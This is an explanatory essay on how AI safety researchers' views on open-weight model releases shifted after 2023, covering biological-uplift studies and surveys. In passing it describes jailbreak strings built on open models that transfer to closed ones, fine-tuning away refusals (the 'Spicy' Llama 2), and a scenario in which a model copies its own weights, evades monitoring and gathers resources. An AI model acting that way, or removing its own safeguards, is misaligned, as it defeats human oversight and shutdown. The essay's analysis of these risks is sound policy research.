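# Why the AI safety community softened on open weights

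## What are open weights, and why did many in AI safety oppose releasing them in 2023?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. If the developer keeps the file private and only lets people use the model, the model is closed.

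In 2023 many people who worried about catastrophic harm from AI argued that developers should not publish the weights of highly capable models. Since then more of them have taken mixed positions, and some have stopped campaigning on the issue. A person who has softened may have lowered their estimate of the risk, come to accept releases they would once have opposed, or kept the old view but said less about it.

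### Weights, servers and source code

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying for training, which is the expensive part. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. The weights took up about 129 gigabytes, and anyone could run the model on two rented graphics processors for about $4 an hour. Running it also requires inference code, the program that runs the model, but Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can easily write this or have a chatbot write it.

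Customers use a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the company's servers. The company can log each request, refuse it, or close the account. Some developers also offer structured access, which gives selected outsiders such as auditors or academics deeper access than the public has, without publishing the weights. Others use a gated download, which gives the weights only to vetted people. Meta tried that with the first LLaMA model in early 2023, but somebody leaked the weights a week later.

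Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a developer must also publish the software that built the dataset, the software that trained the model, and all the training data it can legally share. Llama 2 fell well short because its licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models. Seger and colleagues set licences aside, arguing that a licence will not deter someone who intends serious harm. They used "open-source" for any model whose weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) are public and free, so their argument is about open weights.

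Publishing weights was already common by then. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that had done so, though not always for their most advanced models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and the lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed one.

### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

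*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, and attributes both the benefits and the risks of open models to them.

- Access is broad, because user restrictions are hard to enforce once the file is in circulation.
- Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own choosing), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or examine its internal activity.
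- Users can run it on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to an AI company.
- The developer cannot withdraw it.
- The developer does not see what people do with it.

Some of these differences are matters of degree, since OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples and limit what customers change, while the publisher of an open model can do neither.

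### The case against release

The main statement of the case against releasing open weights is a September 2023 report by Seger and more than twenty co-authors. Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

Their first argument is that release is irreversible. If a published model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, there is, in their phrase, no "undo" function, because the developer cannot reach the copies that people already hold. A corrected version helps only those who install it. Seger told Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast in 2023 that a company that updates a model on its own servers updates it for every user at once, while each holder of a downloaded copy has to fetch the new version. People neglect ordinary software updates too, but those usually improve the product. A safety fix for an AI model often removes a capability, so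 malicious users, and anyone else who wants that capability, have a reason to keep the old copy.

The irreversibility of a release mattered more because, in 2023, a model's safeguards did not reliably stay in place after it was downloaded. Anyone could remove the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of the code that ran it. Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a downloader can fine-tune that training away. Tamper resistance is the degree to which such a safeguard survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Seger and colleagues thought that knowledge equivalent to a graduate course in machine learning would be enough for fine-tuning. They added that giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder than removing a filter, since it takes a suitable dataset as well as computing power and skill. Open weights can also help people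 get around the safeguards on closed models. Researchers had used two open models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The developer also cannot watch for misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that many people run open models through hosting companies, which know what they are hosting and could do some of the monitoring. However, nobody monitors a model running on a private machine.

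All of this was already true of the open models of 2023, which few people regarded as catastrophic. The argument became a warning because its proponents expected capability to keep rising while the cost of using it fell. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that a model equal to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and about $450,000 by September 2022. They deliberately wrote "highly capable" rather than "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still do serious damage. On this view, the lag between open and closed models only postpones the problem.

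People have published software openly for decades, and this has generally made it safer because defenders find the holes and fix them. Seger and colleagues accept this for ordinary software, but tentatively conclude that openness in AI tends to favour attackers. They rely on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who held that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what each side could have learned without publication, and on how easily defenders can devise a fix and spread it. A software bug usually has a complete fix that goes out automatically, whereas a harmful tendency in a neural network may have no known fix.

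Filan described how his colleagues found simple tricks that beat KataGo, an open program that plays the board game Go. The program's developers tried to patch the weakness, and the researchers tested the patches and published the results, which is how defenders of openness say the process works. But the attack did not require the weights, only many games against the program, so keeping a model behind an API protects it less than one might suppose.

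The paper's conclusion was narrower than its reputation. It held that developers should not open "some highly capable foundation models likely to be developed in the near future", "at least not initially". According to a footnote, the paper does not claim that existing models are too risky, and it makes no prediction about the next generation. The paper recommended that developers assess the risks before each release, including what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. It also recommended that governments enforce this where the stakes were high enough. A withheld model might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

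Opinion in the wider community was often cruder. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a post on a forum that many AI safety researchers read, said that safety-minded people who had not thought much about the question tended to feel that releasing powerful systems "seems dangerous and should probably be banned". The post argued that these people worried too much about open models, and that the hostility they were provoking among open-source developers was a real drawback.

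Filan also asked Seger whether a system that is too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to build. She granted that there was an argument for this, but said that a coordinated halt to AI development was unlikely and that it is easier to keep people safe from very dangerous systems if those systems do not spread. The case against open weights thus depends on some models being acceptable for a few companies to have but too dangerous to release to everyone. People who distrust those companies will think few models fit that description.

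The irreversibility argument still appears in almost the same form in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026): once weights are released, the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse them, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

### Marginal risk, uplift and loss of control

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with the internet, closed models and earlier open models. Kapoor and colleagues built their paper around this idea and applied it to two examples. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding security holes in software, because automated tools for this existed long before language models and defenders can use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, which made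 the abuse far easier than with photo-editing software, and victims had few good defences.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against a six-step checklist and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They add that an incomplete analysis may still be right. The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because Kapoor and colleagues asked about evidence on existing models, while Seger and colleagues warned about later ones. Comparing each new open model only with the last one can also mislead, because each increase in risk may look small while the total grows large.

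Uplift is narrower than marginal risk, and researchers can measure it. It is how much better people do at a harmful task when they have access to a model, compared with a control group. Suppose two groups of students plan the same laboratory procedure, one with the internet alone and the other with the internet and a model. If the first group gets half the steps right and the second 60 per cent, the uplift is ten percentage points. The 2023 warnings about biological weapons were in effect predictions of uplift. A model can give uplift and still add little marginal risk, for example if planning was never what held attackers back.

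Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, defines it as having no clear path to regaining control. The next edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines it as a situation where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

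Seger and colleagues describe a scenario they call more speculative than misuse, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, evades monitoring, and acquires money and computing power without anyone's consent. With a closed model, the company might still shut down its servers, but once thousands of people hold copies, there is no single place to shut the model down. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their framework, so a finding of low marginal risk under it doesn't cover this danger.

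### What the 2023 authors granted

Seger told Filan that open-sourcing was "overwhelmingly good" as a general practice, and much of her report covers its benefits. She and her co-authors accepted that outside developers find bugs, biases and safety problems that a company's own staff miss, and that some problems appear only when many people modify a model in many ways. They thought open release helped most with new applications. They credited recent advances in cheap fine-tuning to open-source communities that were short of money and computing power.

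They granted that interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies a model's inner workings, requires full or nearly full access to the model. They doubted that this yet justified openly releasing the largest models, because interpretability techniques were too immature to use on them. They also accepted that open models spread influence and profit beyond a few large companies, though less than enthusiasts claimed. Only rich organisations could train a frontier model from scratch, and a company such as Meta could add outsiders' improvements to its own products.

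They proposed getting as many of these benefits as possible by other means, such as staged release, outside audits and special APIs for researchers. They admitted that these would not make up for everything lost. A company that decides who gets access can favour friendly researchers, and even independent researchers can study only what the company permits.

### Who belongs to the AI safety community

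The AI safety community consists of researchers, organisations and writers whose main concern is catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. It has no membership list or common position, so claims that it opposed open weights, or later softened, describe tendencies. Even Seger and colleagues' report came with a notice that not every author endorsed every claim, and Seger told Filan that she didn't endorse all of them herself.

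Some people are plainly outside the AI safety community, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quoted both in favour of openness alongside Seger and colleagues' warning. Other people are hard to place. EleutherAI describes itself as a non-profit laboratory for interpretability and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), which are core safety topics, and it publishes the weights of its models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub commented on Seger and colleagues' draft, then co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Seger, Sayash Kapoor and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of AI catastrophe, all appear in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

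The published arguments can also obscure their writers' main worry. Seger told Filan that she was concerned about existential risk, but that she and her colleagues wanted the report to reach readers who were not. The report therefore emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and political manipulation.

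## Who changed position after 2023, and in what respect?

Someone can soften by lowering their estimate of the risk, by accepting the release of open weights, or by going silent on the issue. The community's average position can also shift without anyone changing their mind, if new people join who never held the 2023 view.

An explanation for one kind of change may not fit another. Weak evidence of harm could lower someone's estimate of the risk, but it would not explain why a person who is still frightened stops campaigning. Showing that someone changed position also takes two dated statements from that person, and such pairs are rare. Many of the views that now look like changes of position were already in print in November 2023.

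### Mixed views in November 2023

Some of the apparent change comes from how others labelled the 2023 position. CSET put the warning by Seger and colleagues under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models" and left out their next sentence, which included the qualification "at least not initially". A reader who knew the report only from that list would mistake its conditional position for outright opposition, and would then see a change of position whenever one of the co-authors spoke well of open models.

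Dissent also appeared within weeks of Seger and colleagues' report. LessWrong's *Open Source AI*, an index of posts on the forum where much of the AI safety community argues, lists three on the subject from three consecutive days. On 2 November 2023, a writer using the name 1a3orn questioned the evidence that open models would help bioterrorists. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, posted *Thoughts on open source AI* on 3 November, and Daniel Filan posted on 4 November. Readers' votes gave 1a3orn's post 194 points, more than any other post in the index and about three times as many as Marks's 62. The points do not measure agreement, since readers may vote for a careful argument they reject, but they do show that many readers thought the objection worth hearing.

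Marks said that he only about half endorsed his own post, had spent roughly 15 hours on the question and had not checked it with any experts. He took his proposal from cryptography, where researchers who find a flaw warn the people it affects and give them time to repair it before publishing the attack. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used method of producing a short fingerprint of a file, it published proof but withheld the details others would need to repeat the attack for 90 days, so that users could switch to something else.

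Marks wanted a company to go through similar steps before publishing the weights of a powerful model:

1. Evaluators look for significant new harms that the model makes possible. They have every tool a downloader would have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed models.
2. They disclose what they find to the government, a monitor or the people at risk. Marks left open which of these it should be.
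3. The company works with others on defences. If the model writes expert phishing emails, somebody has to provide a free tool that detects them reliably. If it explains how to make a pathogen, DNA synthesis companies have to screen their orders or close.
4. Once the defences are in place, the company may publish.

Unlike cryptographers, Marks set no deadline, so if a defence took ten years to develop, the model would stay closed for ten years. A model that knew how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would never qualify for release. Llama 2 would have qualified immediately, because he thought it enabled no significant new harm. He also considered its release good for the world and for alignment research.

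The effect of this protocol depends on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Marks thought it reasonable to guess that within a few years the best models could cause catastrophes that nobody would know how to prevent. In that case, he admitted, his protocol was "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If dangerous capabilities arrive slowly, as many defenders of openness expect, companies would only have to evaluate a model and then release it. He saw this as an advantage because each side gets roughly the policy it wants if its forecast is right. He also thought that closed models of the same size would probably show the danger first, so a rule triggered by evidence of danger would keep most of the safety benefit.

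Marks's main doubt was that a few testers might miss a harm that millions of users would find. A model that is harmless on its own could also become dangerous a few months later in combination with a newer closed model. A commenter objected that the scheme would in practice ban most open releases, because the list of possible harms is endless, small developers cannot run such evaluations, and nobody else has a reason to build the defences or certify that they are finished. Marks replied that the rule could cover only training runs above some amount of computing power, which addresses the objection about small developers. In the post itself, he had already conceded the incentive problem and suggested that governments fine companies that delay.

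Like Seger and colleagues, Marks would withhold a dangerous model until society can cope with it, and he leaves open releasing it later. They differ mostly in emphasis, since Marks told his own side that it was worrying too much.

The LessWrong index also lists a July 2024 thread by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo credited the disclosure idea to Marks but wanted the period to have a fixed length, because he expected red tape and special interests to stall an open-ended process. He would have required it only if open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones. He thought open models should ideally stay a year or two behind, as he believed they were in 2024. He still feared that attack would outpace defence in the long run.

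### What people have said since

Scott Alexander gives the clearest account of a change of mind. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open. He and others then expected advanced AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model set up as a frontier laboratory. They did not yet know how much would depend on computing power and training. He now thinks people can use an open model but cannot develop it further, so he has lowered his estimate of that particular danger. But researchers had learned how much computing power matters well before 2023, so his change of mind may predate the community's shift.

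He is now neutral for a different reason. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run, considers the misuse risk far from low, and notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He doesn't campaign on the issue because he would rather use political influence on more urgent causes.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research is a clearer case of someone who sees great danger and accepts release anyway. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open models that help amateurs make bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year, but still judged that releasing them would probably do more good than harm. He did not campaign for release, but he advised people worried mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it. By campaigning he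 meant things like op-eds, lobbying, organising company staff and social media campaigns. He did not include simply calling a release unacceptably dangerous, and he sympathised with people who did that. He also wanted outsiders to hold companies to any promise they had already made not to release such models.

Greenblatt wrote partly to put his views on public record, which suggests that he had not set them out in full before. His post is good evidence of what he thought in June 2025, but it gives no evidence that he had changed his mind since 2023.

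The same gap affects Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause mass harm. She rejects a permanent effort to keep such models from terrorists and wants society to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

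Toner also reports that the people she disagrees with tend to imply in public that governments must indefinitely stop dangerous models from spreading. When she pushes a little, many say they want something milder, such as delaying open releases by a year or two, giving defenders time, and preventing China from stealing American models. She suspects that some of them talk about terrorists because AI takeover sounds "wacky". If she is right, part of the softening is people saying in 2025 what they had meant all along. She doesn't name them, so readers can't check their earlier statements.

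Elizabeth Seger made a firm statement on open models in 2023 and has commented on them again recently. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, in which Seger says that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. This is more favourable to open models than anything in the title or abstract of her 2023 report. However, naming the best argument for open models does not necessarily mean that she thinks it outweighs the arguments against them, and her 2023 report had already counted the spread of influence among the benefits.

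Elizabeth Seger has also changed employers. According to her staff profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI, she was a research scholar there before becoming director of digital policy at Demos, a British think tank. By October 2026 she was at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. Demos and the Institute both work on public policy in general, where concentration of power is a common concern. Working there may explain her change of emphasis, but so may the question the journalist asked.

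Other mixed statements come from people with no known 2023 position. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, Dickson (2025) wanted forecasters to take the dangers of open models more seriously, but he was not against open-source AI in general and did not yet support regulating it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for "selective openness" and proposes steps to take now so that safe release remains possible when models are more capable and harder to govern. Bengio and colleagues describe both the benefits of release to researchers and people with fewer resources and the fact that it is irreversible, and they offer marginal risk as one way to weigh the two. Many experts wrote that assessment jointly, so its balance is weak evidence of any one contributor's views.

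It is even harder to tell which organisations changed position. Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have remained "quietly neutral" and that he knows of none that makes open weights the centrepiece of its activism. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open-weight AI, which they treat as collateral damage. He warns that he may not be up to date. He also doesn't name the neutral organisations or say what they were doing in 2023, so their neutrality may not be new.

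### People who did not move

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that criminals could misuse, and building in safeguards against misuse. They reason that enough people are willing to attempt mass murder that somebody will try, and that one success could kill millions. Toner calls the strategy an unusually clear statement of the case for nonproliferation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has not obviously moved either. In 2023 he told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", as Krikorian (2026), who disagrees with him, recalls in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* In July 2026 Amodei was still warning of cyberattacks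 and biological attacks, though Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Those who have not moved can fairly say that nothing since 2023 has refuted the original argument, which was that releases are irreversible and capabilities are rising, not that the models of that year were harmful. A commenter on Greenblatt's post added that speaking up is also tactically useful, because people who call a release a terrible idea in advance will have credibility if it goes wrong.

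### The positions side by side

A dash in the table means we found no statement on open weights from that period, though the person may have made one elsewhere.

| Who | Earlier statement | Later statement | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Seger | 2023, with Seger and colleagues: do not release some highly capable models, "at least not initially" | October 2026, reported by Newsroom America: the clearest argument for open models is preventing concentration of power | Different emphasis; no stated change in her view of the risk |
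| Sam Marks | November 2023, in *Thoughts on open source AI*: release a model once society has defences against it | – | None shown; his view was already mixed |
| Helen Toner | – | 2025, in Toner's essay: the danger is real, but use the delay to prepare | Accepts eventual spread; earlier view unknown |
| Andrew Dickson | – | May 2025, in Dickson's post: open models carry serious risks, but do not regulate them yet | Possibly a new voice |
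| Ryan Greenblatt | – | June 2025, in Greenblatt's post: release would cost many lives, but do not campaign against it | High estimate of risk, accepts release; earlier view unknown |
| Scott Alexander | 2016, by his own account: objected to OpenAI's plan to be open | August 2026, on Astral Codex Ten: neutral, will not campaign | Lower estimate of one danger; chooses not to campaign |
| Most AI safety organisations | – | August 2026, as Astral Codex Ten describes them: "quietly neutral" | Cannot tell whether they were ever louder |
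| Dario Amodei | 2023, recalled by Krikorian: a "very dangerous path" | July 2026, quoted by Willison: warns of misuse, denies ever seeking a ban | No clear change |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | – | 2025, as Toner describes them: prevent the spread of models that criminals could misuse | No softening |

Alexander is the only person in the table with a documented change of mind, and his earlier statement is ten years old. Nobody else in the table opposed open release in print in 2023 and then accepted it. The sample also leans towards moderates, because people who have reached a surprising mixed view are more likely to have a reason to write a post about it than people whose views haven't changed.

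The public advice changed more visibly. In 2023, Seger and colleagues recommended that governments enforce limits on release where the stakes were high enough. By 2025 and 2026, Greenblatt and Alexander, who both worry about AI takeover, were publishing reasons not to fight for such limits. Influential members of the community now give one another different advice, but it would take a survey to find out whether most members' beliefs have changed too.

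### Surveys

Nobody appears to have surveyed the community about open weights more than once. The closest thing to a baseline is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of people at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations. It measured how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a few months before Meta released Llama 2.

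Of the 51 respondents, 43 (84 per cent) agreed with the statement labelled "no unsafe open-sourcing", 29 of them strongly and 14 somewhat. Seven disagreed and one was neutral. Agreement was about average for the survey, but disagreement was unusually high, at 13.7 per cent against an average of 4.6 per cent. Only two of the 50 statements drew more disagreement.

The 84 per cent figure does not measure opposition to open weights, because the statement included the word "unsafe". Marks could have agreed with it, and so could anyone who would release a model after testing it. Schuett and colleagues suspected that statements about release strategies got slightly less support because they were too general, when the right strategy depends on circumstances. They also chose whom to invite, probably favouring people they already knew of, and about half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

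Repeating the survey would reveal a change in opinion only if the change were large. If another 51 experts answered the same question, agreement would have to fall from 84 per cent to about 68 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation. This rough calculation treats both groups as random samples, which is a generous assumption.

Later polls used different questions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a YouCongress poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that people can use to create weapons of mass destruction. That split does not by itself show a softening from the 84 per cent, because the respondents were different and a government ban is a stronger measure than a good practice for companies.

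In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and then the readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports no results on open weights. CaML had picked topics that mattered to its own work, so the omission doesn't mean the community had lost interest. The community is also hard to sample. One critic counted about five of the 14 researchers as working mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted that its panel was unrepresentative.

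Without a repeated survey, nobody can say what share of the community has softened, or how much of any shift comes from people changing their minds rather than from changes in membership. If 84 people in a group of 100 favour restrictions, and 100 newcomers join of whom 50 do, support falls to 67 per cent even though no original member has changed their mind. People who stopped speaking about open weights are the hardest to classify, because they may have been persuaded, been discouraged, or had more urgent work.

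### Three tests for an explanation

There are too few documented cases to measure how much each proposed cause contributed, but one can still ask whether a given cause could have produced a given statement.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed comparably to leading closed ones. R1 cannot explain what Marks wrote in November 2023 or Ngo in July 2024, though it might have influenced what Greenblatt wrote in June 2025. However, Greenblatt may have held his view for years before he wrote it down, in which case R1 may have had nothing to do with his post.

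Greenblatt, who does technical research, and Toner, who works on policy, both published mixed positions in 2025. If researchers softened because they need open models for their experiments, those who study the inner workings of models should have softened more than policy analysts, who can mostly do their jobs without the weights. That both took mixed positions counts slightly against research needs as the whole explanation, but this compares only two people.

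One way to test a proposed cause is to remove it from someone's argument and see whether the conclusion still stands. If opposing open weights did not reduce political influence, Alexander would lose his main reason for staying out of the fight. Greenblatt mentions the political downside too, but he also thinks release is probably beneficial on balance, so he would still have no reason to campaign against it. The test relies on published reasoning, and people do not always publish the reasons that matter most to them, as Seger told Filan about the 2023 report.

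## Did weak findings on biological uplift change minds?

Biological weapons were central to the 2023 case against open weights, so members of the AI safety community had a good reason to relax when, early in 2024, two research teams looked for uplift and found no clear effect. But AI companies reported growing danger in 2025, and several of the softer statements date from after that.

### The claim that open weights would spread pandemic agents

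Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave the starkest warning in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). They argued that publishing the weights of more capable models would give many people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, however well the developer had safeguarded the models before release.

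The researchers organised a hackathon in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played bioterrorists trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus because people today have immunity from its modern descendants, so a release would probably fail to spread. Participants questioned Meta's chat version of Llama 2 alongside "Spicy", a version that an outside developer had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training.

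Participants were told to make their murderous intentions obvious in every prompt, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction strictly. Llama 2 almost always refused people who announced that they were terrorists, so on such prompts it could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which nobody could yet test.

Meta's version refused almost every time. The Spicy version, whose safeguards had been removed for about $200, nearly always tried to answer. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of key information. Nobody gathered everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came close. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful.

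The experiment had no group that used only the internet. It showed that a model without safeguards helps a self-declared terrorist more than one that refuses his requests, which few people doubted. It could not show that the model helped more than a search engine, so it did not measure uplift.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They claimed that a model makes information quicker to find and easier to understand, even if that information is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. They conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but they were certain that later models would. They recommended holding developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe and requiring them to insure against it.

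### 1a3orn's critique

Within weeks 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a LessWrong post that readers rated highly. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' report and judged each against two principles.

The substitution principle requires evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, while the blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments restrict uranium rather than physics textbooks. If 99.9 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon has nothing to do with knowledge, a model that supplies the knowledge barely changes the danger.

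1a3orn thought the citations failed both tests. The best of them were statements by Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and called the effect small but growing. It did not publish the data, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Another cited paper described ways a model might help and called most of them speculative.

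That left one experiment, a study by some of the people who later worked on the Llama 2 hackathon. Groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and received some alarming answers, but no comparison group tried the same thing with Google. 1a3orn found that other policy papers relied on this study too.

The post was just as critical of Gopal and colleagues. 1a3orn argued that if their conclusion was about future models, an experiment on Llama 2 did little to support it, and that their argument about ease would apply equally to web search, which also saves people from searching printed journals. 1a3orn also objected that an experiment without a control group cannot show that open models are fine.

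*Propaganda or Science* ended by pointing out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety, had funded much of the research and also the policy organisations that cited it. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie somewhere between everyone honestly overlooking the missing control groups and the foundation paying for research to cite in support of a ban. People who fund and cite one another can still be right, so the missing control groups are the stronger complaint.

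The comments under the post are better evidence of how the critique affected people's opinions. One reader agreed that current models did not seem very helpful to bioterrorists and that existing papers had not run the experiments needed to find out. But the same reader expected that any model able to help substantially with curing cancer would probably help bioterrorists too. Others replied that Seger and colleagues had never claimed existing models were too risky. One defender of open source thought his side would eventually lose the argument that AI is no use for making weapons, because AI was becoming useful for so many things.

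The safety community caused some of the confusion itself. One commenter complained that people conflated the risks of existing models with those of future ones, and reported that one of the hackathon paper's authors had asserted that same week that releasing Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. Another commenter, a member of the AI safety community, said they were among the main people disputing that assertion.

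Readers who feared future models stopped relying on the studies 1a3orn attacked but still accepted their conclusion. They were worried because of how they expected capabilities to develop, and the experiments had contributed little to that worry.

### Two studies with control groups

RAND, an American policy research organisation, soon added the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise in which 12 main teams of three people had up to seven weeks and 80 hours per person to write a plan for a biological attack. The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios with different kinds of attacker. For each one, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed language models.

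Four experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four others did the same for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, so a low score on either lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. One team's plan scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, for a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

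Teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 averaged by teams with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, meaning a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64 per cent of the time if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around models' refusals, scored highest. Its chat logs showed that this was mostly due to careful reading of the academic literature. Part of its lead arose because it skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

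OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of a larger group over a much shorter time. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Each person answered five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a single session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model marked the answers out of 10.

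With GPT-4, the experts' scores rose by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, while the students' rose by 0.25 and 0.41. Participants did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, which they did because running many tests makes it more likely that some will come out positive by luck. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction, and the gain would have been significant.

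OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It also found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online without AI than it had expected. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, it suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise holds attackers back more than a lack of information does. This supports 1a3orn's blocker principle, and OpenAI's staff had no obvious wish to support his argument.

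### What the null results could not rule out

A study may find no significant effect because the effect is small, or because the study is too small to detect a large one. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the scores that Mouton and colleagues published, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. With 12 teams, the study could not rule out a gain of 0.8, which would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3.

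OpenAI had only 25 people in each arm of each group, and it admitted it could have detected only very large effects. It also pointed out that the usual statistical conventions are meant to prevent false alarms. For a possible weapon of mass destruction, a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so a convention that tolerates many missed dangers is a poor guide.

The teams in the RAND study used models with their safeguards in place. One model refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but in small pieces that users had to check. This was a fair test of what a customer gets from a closed service, but someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes away its refusals has a more helpful tool. OpenAI avoided this problem for the experts in its study by giving them a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. The students used the ordinary version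 and spent a good deal of time trying to get around its refusals.

Both studies also assessed only written work. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND had overstated its results by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had examined only the writing of plans. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues were more careful, and said that they had not measured how far existing models were from being useful.

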